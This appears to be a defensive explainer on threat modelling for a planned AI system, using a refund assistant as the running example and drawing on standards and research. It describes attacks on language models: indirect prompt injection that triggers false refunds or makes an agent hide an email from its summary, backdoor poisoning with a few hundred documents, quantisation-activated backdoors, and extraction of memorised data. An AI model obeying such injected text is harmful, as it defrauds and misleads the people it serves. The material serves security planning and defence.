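# Preliminary threat modelling for an AI system at concept stage: assets, attack surface, threat actors and security classification

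## What a threat model can settle before the system exists

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to work out how someone could attack it and what its makers should do about that. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what the system must protect, what attackers could do, who they might be and how the organisation will respond. Microsoft employees did much of the early work on threat modelling, for ordinary software, between about 1999 and 2012. AI systems need threat models too, and they can fail in additional ways. For example, an attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from or hide instructions in a document that the model will later read.

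Planners make a preliminary threat model at concept stage, while the organisation is still deciding whether to build the system and what it is for. They have very little to study at that point. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book* (2025) describes early military projects as "little more than a single statement of user need". Planners can still infer from such a statement what the system will hold and what it will have permission to do, which in turn suggests who would want to attack it. The finished system's weak points are much harder to foresee because they depend on a design that nobody has made yet.

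### The basic terms

Suppose a retailer plans an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Anything whose theft, alteration or loss would cause harm | The permission to make payments |
| Threat | An act that could cause that harm | A customer hides instructions in an email to trigger a false refund |
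| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker could exploit | The model cannot reliably tell the retailer's instructions from text in an email |
| Risk | The size of the harm combined with its likelihood | Frequent small losses, with a small chance of a very large one |
| Attack surface | All the points where an attacker could put something in, take something out or change something | The inbox, the order database, the connection to the payment system |
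| Trust boundary | A line where data or commands pass between parts trusted to different degrees | The step at which a stranger's email reaches the model |
| Confidentiality | No unauthorised disclosure | One customer cannot obtain another's address |
| Integrity | No unauthorised change | No outsider can alter the refund rules |
| Availability | Access when needed | A flood of junk email does not stop the service |

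Specialists define "threat" differently. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as well as attacks. *Threat Modelling*, from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), uses the word more narrowly, for an action that causes the denial, alteration or disclosure of an asset. Some people in security use it for the attacker, as Shostack + Associates note in *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. GDS's sense best suits a model of hostile action, with "threat actor" for whoever is responsible for the action.

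The definitions in NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* cover the boundary of an environment as well as that of a system, so the attack surface includes both the finished product and the computers on which engineers train the model.

### Four questions

Most current threat modelling follows four questions:

1. What are we working on? The team agrees on a description of the system, often a diagram of how data moves through it.
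2. What can go wrong? The answer is a list of threats.
3. What are we going to do about it? For each threat the team can reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else.
4. Did we do a good enough job? The team looks back at whether the work found real problems and repaid the effort.

Adam Shostack, a security consultant, developed the four-question framework between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) recounts that an article he wrote in 2008 still had five stages, and that the modern wording first appeared in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. His fourth question is "Did we do a good job?" The words "good enough" come from the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, including Shostack. He accepts that the change helps beginners, but thinks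 it draws attention away from long-term quality because "enough" is hard to define. The softer wording seems to suit the concept stage better, because the model has to be good enough for the organisation's current decision and there is no system yet against which to test anything more.

Shostack also objects when people change the first question to "What are we building?", because that suggests a team must analyse the whole system at once. This matters for an early model because planners at concept stage are working on a set of choices, such as whether the assistant may issue refunds itself or only propose them to a member of staff. They can examine that choice without knowing the rest of the design.

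### What planners know, and what they must assume

A concept paper usually covers the system's purpose, users and data sources, whether the organisation will build or rent a model, where the system will run and which tools it should have. It usually lacks an architecture, code and a list of suppliers. The paper still provides enough information to answer the first question in outline and about half of the second.

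NIST's method for estimating likelihood splits the second question into two judgements, which assessors then combine. They first judge how likely someone is to attempt an attack, based on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target, and then how likely an attempt is to do harm. Planners can reason about attempts from the system's purpose and data alone. To judge whether an attempt would do harm, they need to know the system's weaknesses and defences, and NIST notes that early in a system's life they may not know whether defences are present or effective.

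There are exceptions. Deciding to run the system without an outside network connection makes network attacks less likely, however the code is written. Some weaknesses also come with the type of component. A team that plans to have a language model read a public inbox can assume from the start that strangers will try to slip instructions into their messages.

An assessment can start from attackers, from assets and the harm their loss would do, or from weaknesses. NIST warns that the choice of starting point can cause assessors to miss risks, and recommends a second pass from a different one. Assessors can find few weaknesses before there is a system to inspect, so at concept stage it makes sense to start one pass from assets and the other from attackers.

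Planners can respond to a threat by dropping a tool, declining to collect a kind of data, or abandoning the project, and later teams will lack these options. Planners can name particular defences only provisionally. To judge whether the threat model is sound, a reviewer can check its reasoning but cannot yet try to break into the system.

The remaining answers go into the model as assumptions, which are claims the model depends on but nobody can yet check. Examples are "The supplier will not keep our customers' emails" and "Staff will approve every refund above £50". A useful entry gives the claim, the conclusions that rest on it, the person who will be able to confirm it and the event that would overturn it. Precise scores add nothing at this stage. NIST says the information available when an organisation first considers a system may be "nonspecific and highly uncertain". It suggests a qualitative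 assessment with only a few factors, leaving scales of 0 to 100 for later assessments that draw on tests of the defences.

### Where official processes place the work

The most explicit requirement is in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI. It became a European standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Under provision 5.1.2-1, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must make a thorough assessment and document the problem it wants to solve, the AI security risks and the strategies for reducing them.

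That provision does not mention a threat model. The term comes up in provision 5.1.3-1, under which developers and operators must analyse threats and manage the risks. Their threat modelling should include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious material in the training data;
- model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from the model's outputs;
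- membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI also defines threat modelling as part of design and development. On a strict reading, then, an organisation must produce a written security assessment when it makes the decision. A preliminary threat model is a natural way to do this, but it isn't compulsory. Other provisions directly affect concept-stage choices. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to manage the risk from superfluous abilities, as when a team uses a model that handles several kinds of input for a task that needs only one.

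The UK government splits the work differently. Government Security Group's *Secure by Design Activities* starts with listing a service's assets and assessing their importance, followed by a threat assessment, threat modelling, a risk assessment and agreeing a set of controls. A threat assessment is a report on likely attackers. According to Government Security Group's *Sourcing a threat assessment*, it should rate each attacker from very low to very high and describe their motivation, intent and capability. Specialists from outside the project team write it, and the project should obtain it in "discovery" or "alpha", the phases in which a government team researches a problem and then tries out possible solutions. The Department for Education's *Discovery activities* puts the asset list, the ranking of assets and the threat assessment in discovery.

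Threat modelling itself takes place in the design and build phase. Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* describes it as a series of workshops in which people who know the architecture map components, interfaces and trust boundaries. Nobody can do this at concept stage because there is no architecture yet. A preliminary threat model therefore gathers the assets and attackers that the UK sequence identifies early and adds a rough sketch of the attack surface, but the workshops are still needed later.

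The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires an ethical risk assessment at the outset of every AI project. The timing for security is looser, as teams must analyse risks specific to AI "from the earliest practicable opportunity". They must also analyse reasonable threats for the intended setting, which should cover the development environment, supply chain and data sources. JSP 936 also requires the ministry's Secure by Design approach from the definition of a capability to its disposal. This matches the principle in Defence Digital's *Secure by Design* (2023) that teams own their cyber risk "from concept to disposal".

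So the duty applies from the concept stage, but the method is unsettled. The Ministry of Defence lists the use of Secure by Design at the pre-concept and concept stages among its open research problems, and invites companies and academics to propose solutions. JSP 936 shows one difficulty. Who must approve a project depends on its residual ethical risk, which is the risk that remains if the planned safeguards are in place and working. At the outset those safeguards are only planned, so the approval depends on assuming that they will be built and will work.

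### The case for starting early, and the case against

Shostack argues for threat modelling early because some decisions are easy to change only at that stage. He compares software with poured concrete because once other programs depend on an interface, each change to it forces changes elsewhere. He gives the example of a company that photographs identity documents at sign-up, never uses the pictures again and still has to keep them secure. He argues from experience and analogy and gives no measurements of the savings, so the size of the benefit remains a matter of judgement.

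Classified training data is a stronger example than his. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data takes at least the same classification as the data, and possibly a higher one, because many items together can reveal more than each does alone. After training, the team cannot simply delete the classified files and release the model, but would have to train another without them. At concept stage, the team only has to change the plan to leave those files out.

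However, early security work also has drawbacks. The Ministry of Defence concedes that interference at the earliest stages could add so much cost and effort to the design that the project itself needs rethinking. A more troubling objection is that designers may later mistake an early model's guesses for settled facts. For example, a planner might write down a guess that only staff will use the assistant. Two years later, when the public also has access, a designer could find the sentence in an approved document and rely on it. The ministry describes this general problem in long-lived equipment, where engineers may forget the assumptions behind a design as time passes and a new generation takes over.

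This danger is real, but skipping the early model would not remove it. A team without one still makes assumptions about users, suppliers and attackers, and nobody can check them if they aren't written down. Writing a guess down does give it more authority, which is a reason to label it as a guess, date it and return to it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto favours "continuous refinement over a single delivery". GDS recommends a review every two months and new sessions every year or before a significant change of architecture. Teams may not keep this up, and the Ministry of Defence counts sustaining security work through a system's life among its unsolved problems.

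### Three meanings of "security classification"

Planners want an early threat model to end in a security classification, and people use that phrase for three different labels.

A secrecy marking controls who may see information. The JSP 936 rule about training data concerns these markings. A threat model can also need one because it is in effect a guide for attackers. GDS expects finished threat-modelling diagrams to carry at least the UK government marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

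An impact category ranks a system by the harm that a compromise would do, as in the US federal scheme in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004). A security level, as the research organisation RAND uses the term, ranks a system from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker it can likely withstand.

A single system can rate very differently on secrecy, the damage a break-in could do and the strength of its likely attackers. The refund assistant might run on a publicly available model and hold nothing a government would mark secret, yet an attacker who took control of it could empty an account. Its likely attackers are fraudsters, so the retailer may have no reason to prepare for a foreign intelligence service. A search tool for a small archive of secret files could have the opposite ratings. It would carry a strict marking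 and probably face a determined state, but a day offline would do little harm. If a planner writes only "classification: high", the designers must guess whether to restrict who may read the files, limit the damage from a break-in or prepare for a stronger attacker.

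## Listing what is worth attacking: weights, data, know-how and tool access

An asset register is a table of the planned system's assets. Planners can draft one by reading the concept paper twice, once for nouns and once for verbs. The nouns mostly name information, such as the emails, orders and model that the refund assistant will need. The verbs, which are easy to overlook, name actions the system will have permission to take, such as "issue refunds".

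Each entry gives the asset's name, where it will live, who will hold it, and the harm that would follow from disclosure, alteration and loss. An early register for the refund assistant might include these rows:

| Asset | Location and holder | Harm if disclosed | Harm if altered | Harm if lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails | The retailer's mail server; the model's supplier also receives them | Breach of customers' privacy | A forged complaint earns a refund | Staff cannot settle complaints |
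| Returns policy | The retailer's document store | None, as it is already public | One false sentence extends every refund period | The assistant cannot judge claims |
| Permission to issue refunds | The payment company's system; the assistant holds a key | Anyone with the key can make payments | Somebody raises the limit | Customers wait for their money |
| Record of the assistant's actions | Not yet known | Breach of customers' privacy | A fraudster hides a false refund | Nobody can tell which refunds were false |

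The register needs separate columns for the three kinds of harm. A planner using a single "sensitivity" column would rate the returns policy at zero, although a forged line in it could be expensive. If the concept doesn't specify an asset's location or holder, the planner records an assumption or leaves a visible gap.

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, separates business assets, such as training data, from the system assets that store or process them, such as the training system. An attacker reaches the business assets through the system assets. At concept stage, planners can list most of the business assets, but many of the system assets have not been designed yet.

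The same information can also be stored in several places. A customer's complaint might be in the inbox, a search index, the logs and, if the retailer trains a model on old complaints, the model. The register should record every copy, since deleting or locking one does not affect the others.

ETSI lists "Identify, track and protect the assets" among its principles for development rather than design, so a team could comply by writing its asset register after the concept stage. But the team would struggle to write the security assessment that ETSI requires at the time of the decision if it didn't know what there was to protect. The trade publication AI News reports that the full inventory must also cover how the assets depend on and connect to each other, though a concept paper can give only a rough indication of this.

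### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model if they have the hardware. How much that matters depends on whether the organisation trains its own model, adapts a public one or rents access to somebody else's.

The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models, are among its developer's most valuable assets. A thief could run the model at once without paying for the research or training. The developer could never take back a stolen copy, because people who had it could pass it on. NTIA, a US government agency, made the same point about published weights in its 2024 report on open weights. The developer would also have no control over how people used the model, and they could remove its safeguards by training it further.

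An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. An organisation can fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on the organisation's own examples. A thief gains nothing by stealing the public weights, but whatever the fine-tuning added is worth stealing. Sometimes this is an adapter, a small extra file that the software loads alongside the public weights. Its size makes it easier to smuggle out than a frontier model. An attacker could also alter the public weights, so the organisation needs to know that the file it downloaded is the one the developer published.

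The refund assistant would probably use a rented model. The retailer would send text to a supplier, receive text back and never hold the weights. If the weights were stolen, the loss would be the supplier's, so the retailer can leave them out of its register. It would still list its account and keys, the emails that now leave its computers, and the service itself, which the supplier could change or withdraw. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune the model. The retailer's examples would then shape weights that only the supplier holds, and these belong in the register with the supplier named as holder. NTIA notes that running an open-weight model locally avoids sharing data with its developer, which is one reason to accept the work of guarding a model oneself.

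### Training data, and how much of it stays in the weights

Disclosure of training data may breach privacy law, alteration can corrupt what the model learns, and loss prevents the organisation from training the model again. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, gives its top proposed priority to tracking where data came from and what conditions are attached to it, such as consent or a use agreement. It also recommends that organisations record how they transform data for training, partly because an unexplained change could be a sign of poisoning. A planner can start on this at concept stage by noting the source of each dataset and whether its owner has agreed to the planned use.

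Securing the dataset may not be enough to protect its contents, because a fine-tuned model can store parts of it. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. They split each dataset in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities each model gave to a sensitive item, such as a phone number. Both models learn what phone numbers look like, so the comparison cancels out that shared knowledge. If the model trained on a particular number gives it a much higher probability than the other model does, it has probably stored that number. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over the item's tokens (word fragments).

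In one test, researchers added an invented patient identifier to each of a set of published clinical cases and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone, so a model could answer correctly only from memory. They ran similar tests on student essays and invented job applications. Memorisation was greater with smaller datasets and kept increasing when training went on too long.

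To avoid overtraining, engineers normally stop when the model no longer improves on examples it hasn't seen. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this removed much of the memorisation but left some, and that it protected rare items least. They mixed twenty examples, each with a random four-digit number to learn, into a training set of 2,000. The model memorised the twenty numbers almost perfectly while its average performance looked good. The average depends mostly on the ordinary examples, so it can keep improving while the model memorises the unusual ones. An organisation that fine-tunes on a few thousand of its own records and judges the result by overall accuracy could therefore miss the problem. The researchers' remedy, a penalty during training, brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. They have not tested it against an attacker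 who adapts to it.

It is less clear how much an outsider could extract from a fine-tuned model. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) worked with 26,306 German hospital discharge reports and trained models to write each patient's follow-up plan. Personal names appear in the input for this task, but the model never has to produce them. The researchers then gave each model the fifty tokens before a name in a report, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name correctly. This imitates an attacker who has the anonymised reports and wants to recover the names.

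| Model | Correct names before fine-tuning | Correct names after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 |

The counts before fine-tuning are not zero, presumably because a model can guess a common name from its first letter and the surrounding text. Fine-tuning raised the count for the three smaller models in the table and lowered it for the two larger ones. Even where the count rose from 25 to 91, the number of different names stayed at 15, so the rise is less alarming than it looks. However, Szep and colleagues found that more elaborate prompts generally extracted at least as much as this method. They also found that a name's frequency in the reports was a poor guide to whether the model would reveal it, so a planner can't assume that a rare name is safe.

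Model size is also an unreliable guide to memorisation. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models memorise significantly more when fine-tuning changes their parameters. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training at the best point, and they warn that any claim about size depends on the training settings.

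It seems sensible, then, to give fine-tuned weights the same sensitivity as their training data until someone has tested the actual model. This may be too cautious for some large models, but nobody can run the test at concept stage, and the Ministry of Defence already applies a similar rule to models trained on classified data. The planner can also ask whether the project needs to fine-tune on sensitive records. The assistant could instead look up a customer's order when needed, which keeps the order out of the weights. Another option is prompt-based tuning, which learns an addition to the model's input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the 2025 comparison of fine-tuning methods, memorisation with this method stayed low regardless of model size.

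### Know-how

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include ways of cleaning training data, improving a model after its main training, and making it cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) excludes weights, raw data and knowledge that is already public.

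An organisation cannot confine an insight to a few guarded servers, as it can its weights. A training recipe exists in code on engineers' laptops, an internal document, messages between colleagues and people's heads. A spy could steal the code or the document, or get an engineer to talk about it. Some of the most valuable insights are also the simplest. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

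They suggest looking at four properties to see how exposed an insight is:

- its size, since a person can memorise a short idea but not tens of thousands of lines of code;
- the number of people who need it for their work;
- the places where it exists, including people's memories;
- how much outsiders can infer from the product's behaviour.

Its value to a thief depends on how well it transfers to other models and how soon somebody else will discover it.

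Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these could still sell the insight. The potential gain is large, because between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model.

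RAND's account rests mainly on the judgement of twenty experts, consulted around a workshop in May 2025, together with a review of published work. It does not estimate the loss from the theft of any particular insight, and it leaves each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection. Most concept papers will contain few such insights. The retailer has no new training method to lose, but it may have a good way of spotting false claims that it wouldn't want fraudsters to learn about. An organisation with valuable insights may choose to protect them more or less strongly than its weights, so they need their own row.

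### System prompts and retrieved documents

In the refund assistant, the retailer's software would send the model the customer's email along with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and perhaps retrieved documents such as the returns policy. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling for AI counts the integrity of all this material as an asset. Alteration is usually the worst thing that can happen to a system prompt because it affects every conversation. Disclosure may be only embarrassing, unless the prompt contains something like the amount below which nobody checks a refund. Planners can decide at concept stage to keep passwords and rules that must stay secret out of the prompt.

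Many document search systems turn each document into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and store them. Karagjaur lists embeddings as a separate asset because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the original text from them. An index of confidential documents therefore needs the same protection as the documents.

### The authority to act

The refund assistant's payment connection is an asset because it gives the assistant authority to make payments that the retailer's bank will treat as the retailer's own. It is the part of the assistant that can lose money fastest, but a planner who lists only databases and files could leave it out because it holds almost no information.

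The register should list the assistant's authority separately from the credential that proves it. If a thief copies a credential, such as a password or key, the retailer can cancel it and issue another. But a fraudster can misuse the assistant's authority without stealing anything, by writing an email that persuades the assistant to pay. The key never leaves the retailer's system and every login looks normal. For the authority, the register should record what the assistant may do, up to what amount, who must approve it and whether anyone can reverse it. An entry such as "may refund up to £50 to the card used for the purchase, without approval" gives a reviewer something to question, while "access to the payment system" is too vague to be useful.

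Permissions can also combine to let an assistant do something nobody meant to allow. Reading orders is fairly harmless if the assistant can't send anything out, and so is sending email if it has nothing private to send. But an assistant with both permissions can send one customer's address to another. Planners should assess the actions named in the concept together as well as one at a time.

Official guidance can make this easy to miss. NIST's draft profile recommends an inventory of models, keys, agents (AI systems that take actions for their users) and data, along with "their integrations and permissions". This is just as useful for a refund assistant, but NIST puts it in the column about using AI for cyber defence. In the column about securing AI systems, where the retailer would look, the draft says that standard practice applies and warns that AI hidden inside purchased products can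 be hard to find. The wording may change, as NIST collected comments for the next draft at a workshop in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that cyber agencies from five countries published more specific advice in May 2026, in a guide to adopting AI agents.

Microsoft suggests asking early which actions the system should never take. For the refund assistant, one might be paying into any account other than the one the customer paid from. This rule is easy to set at concept stage, and the designers can build the payment connection to reject any other account, whatever the model outputs.

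### Logs

Microsoft recommends logging prompts and their context, and recording which input led to each action. Without these records, the retailer could not work out which refunds were false. But the logs then contain everything customers wrote and everything the assistant looked up, and often more staff can read the logs than could read the originals. An attacker who can edit the logs can hide what happened. Planners should enter the logs in the register as soon as they decide to keep any, and note who may read them and how long the retailer will store them.

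### Users' trust in the outputs

Microsoft also lists users' trust in the system as an asset. It argues that teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures in them do the most lasting damage, though it gives no figures for this. By contrast, Karagjaur's thesis includes the model's output in its diagram of how a model answers a query, but states that the output corresponds to none of the listed assets.

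Trust is hard to list in an asset register because it has no location or holder, but leaving it out seems worse. A customer wrongly told that the refund period has expired may give up a valid claim, and an attacker can cause that harm without stealing data or money. A workable compromise is to list the outputs that people will rely on and what they will do as a result. "Statements about refund rights, on which customers decide whether to claim" is specific enough to analyse. An output needs less protection if nobody would act on it without checking it.

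### What two published lists leave out

Neither Microsoft's list nor Karagjaur's would be enough for the refund assistant.

| Asset | Microsoft | Karagjaur |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Not listed | Listed |
| Training data | Only as sensitive business data in general | Listed |
| Know-how | Not listed | Listed, as intellectual property and the development process |
| System prompts and retrieved documents | Listed, for their integrity | Users' input and embeddings only |
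| Credentials | Not listed | Not listed |
| Authority to act | Listed, as the integrity of an agent's actions | Not listed |
| Logs | Recommended as a safeguard, but not listed | Not listed |
| Users' trust and safety | Listed | Not listed |

Microsoft presents its list as common examples, so leaving out an asset doesn't mean Microsoft considers it unimportant. It even names model theft as a threat elsewhere in the same guidance. Its list suits a team that builds a product around an existing model, whereas Karagjaur's suits a team that trains and runs a model.

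Karagjaur tested the thesis's model of an AI system against Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model, and gave the thesis's model a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1. The score measures how many of the system assets in the thesis exist in a real deployment, not whether the thesis omitted any. A language model running on its own cannot take actions such as issuing refunds, so testing one would not show that the authority to act is missing from the list. A team that rents a model and connects it to tools would do better to start from Microsoft's list and add credentials and logs. A team that trains its own model could start from Karagjaur's list, but must add the authority to act once the concept includes a verb like "pay" or "send".

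## Mapping where the planned system could be attacked

The asset register lists what an attacker would want from the refund assistant. To see how an attacker might reach those assets, planners draw a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element:

- outside parties, meaning people and organisations the team does not control;
- processes, meaning software that does something with data;
- stores, where data rests;
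- flows, the arrows along which data or commands move.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, sketch a typical business system built on a language model. It consists of the model, the software that feeds the model and acts on its replies, the data sources, and the outside applications that the software can operate. A planner can start from that skeleton and fill in the nouns and verbs of the concept paper. For the refund assistant, a first version has eight flows:

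| From | To | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an email address | Inbox | A complaint | Crossed inward |
| Inbox | Assistant software | The text of the complaint | Crossed inward |
| Order database and returns policy | Assistant software | Order details and rules | None, if only staff can edit them |
| Assistant software | Supplier's model | All of the above, with the system prompt | Crossed outward |
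| Supplier's model | Assistant software | A reply, or a request to issue a refund | Crossed inward |
| Assistant software | Payment company | A refund order | Crossed outward |
| Assistant software | Customer | An email | Crossed outward |
| Assistant software | Logs | A record of everything | None |

An inward crossing is an entry point and an outward crossing is an exit point, so planners can read both off the last column.

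People are most likely to get the second row wrong. A stranger wrote the email, and storing it in an inbox on the retailer's own server does not make its contents any safer. A network engineer would draw the boundary around that server and trust everything inside it, but for an AI system it works better to draw boundaries according to who could have written the text. The order database may then need a boundary too, if it has a "delivery notes" field that customers fill in.

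The model's reply also crosses a trust boundary into the retailer's system, partly because the supplier runs the model. The retailer would need a boundary there even if it ran the model itself, because a model that has just read a stranger's email may be following the stranger's instructions. The model's output therefore deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text it read.

At concept stage, some arrows will be guesses. Planners can draw these as dashed lines and record each as an assumption. They should also draw a second, smaller diagram of how the model is built and deployed, from data collection through training to the machine that runs it. For a rented model, most of that diagram is a single box labelled with the supplier's name.

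### What an attacker could control

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim, the stage of the life cycle and what the attacker can control. The last is the most useful to a planner with a diagram of the system, because each kind of control applies to particular arrows in it.

| What the attacker controls | Where this could happen | Attacks it allows |
|---|---|---|
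| Training data | Public text behind the supplier's model; old complaints, if the retailer fine-tunes on them | Data poisoning |
| The model itself | A model file from a third party; a service for fine-tuning | Model poisoning; removal of safety training |
| Queries | Any channel through which a user gets answers | Jailbreaks, which get past a model's restrictions; extraction of the system prompt, training data or model |
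| Material the model reads while working | Emails, retrieved documents, web pages | Indirect prompt injection |

The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It has no class for copying the weights from a server or for an employee selling a password, so a planner who used it as a complete checklist would miss most ordinary break-ins.

### Training data

Many poisoning attacks are designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger.

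Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is so much text that the attack looked impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

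The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to drop its refusals after a trigger. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

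The result does not establish 250 as a general threshold, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and a subtler one may need more examples. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

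Still, the result is evidence that a few bad records can do harm even among many good ones. If the retailer fine-tunes on its archive of complaints, anyone who can send it a few hundred emails can add a few hundred training examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar real cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, and spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from what the public sent them. Ruling out automatic learning from live emails closes this entry point, and writing that rule into the concept takes no extra work.

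ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoning in public data only after training, if at all. Provision 5.2.4-2 therefore requires them to document where the data came from and how they obtained it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time, so that developers can later check whether a reported attack affected their data.

### Components and hosting

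A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training. They also point out that nobody can audit a model's weights by reading them, as an organisation often can with open-source software. Developers often quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built models that look harmless at full precision but turn harmful once quantised, so a team that plans to run a compressed model should also plan to test the compressed version.

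ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they release. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A matching hash shows that the file arrived unchanged, but not that the original was clean. ETSI also requires organisations to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Since evaluations can miss a backdoor, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm a bad output can do.

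The diagram should show weight theft as a risk wherever a copy of the weights will exist: the training machines, the store of finished models, the servers that answer queries and the backups. RAND has catalogued the routes a thief might take, but at this stage it is enough to mark the copies and ask whether each is necessary. If the retailer rents a model, its diagram will have no copies to mark.

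A team that trains a model needs a boundary between the training environment and the live system. Under ETSI's provision 5.2.2-3, training data that is not public must stay in the training environment. But the finished model has to move to the live system, and the experiments on memorisation showed that it can contain some of that data.

### Queries

Some attackers need only the ability to put questions to the model and read the answers.

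In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out its design or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is impossible in general, and that even building a model that behaves identically is computationally very hard. But they also cite Carlini and colleagues, who used only queries to find the internal width of commercial language models and recover most of the information in one layer. That falls far short of stealing the model, but an attacker who knows more about a model's internals can mount stronger attacks of other kinds.

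In training-data extraction, an attacker tries to recover records the model has memorised, as Szep and colleagues did with the names in hospital reports. In general, the more the attacker already knows about a record, the more of the rest the model is likely to reveal.

Membership inference requires less information from the model, because the attacker already has the record and only has to learn whether it was in the training data. Models usually fit their training examples better than other examples, so the simplest method is to measure the model's error on the record and compare it with a threshold, such as the average error on training data. An error below the threshold suggests that the model was trained on the record. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Most research on membership inference concerns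 classifiers, so the danger is less certain for an assistant that writes emails. Model inversion against an image classifier can produce a picture that resembles those in a category, but not an actual training picture.

Two decisions in the concept affect all these attacks: what the interface returns and how many queries a person can make. An attacker learns more from a service that reports the model's probabilities than from one that returns only text. ETSI requires controls on any interface offered to outside customers and gives rate limits as an example, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around such limits. If the training data is very sensitive, planners can also consider differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. It protects against membership inference but not model extraction,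 and it usually makes the model less accurate.

### Text from strangers

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses in language-model applications to this, and compare it to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker is the system's main user and indirect if the attacker plants the text in something the model will read.

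*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to find such attacks. The organisers built 41 scenarios in which a model did ordinary work, such as sorting email, fixing code or operating a website. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, for example the body of a marketing email. To succeed, the text generally had to make the model take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, the text had to make the model mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gave the user.

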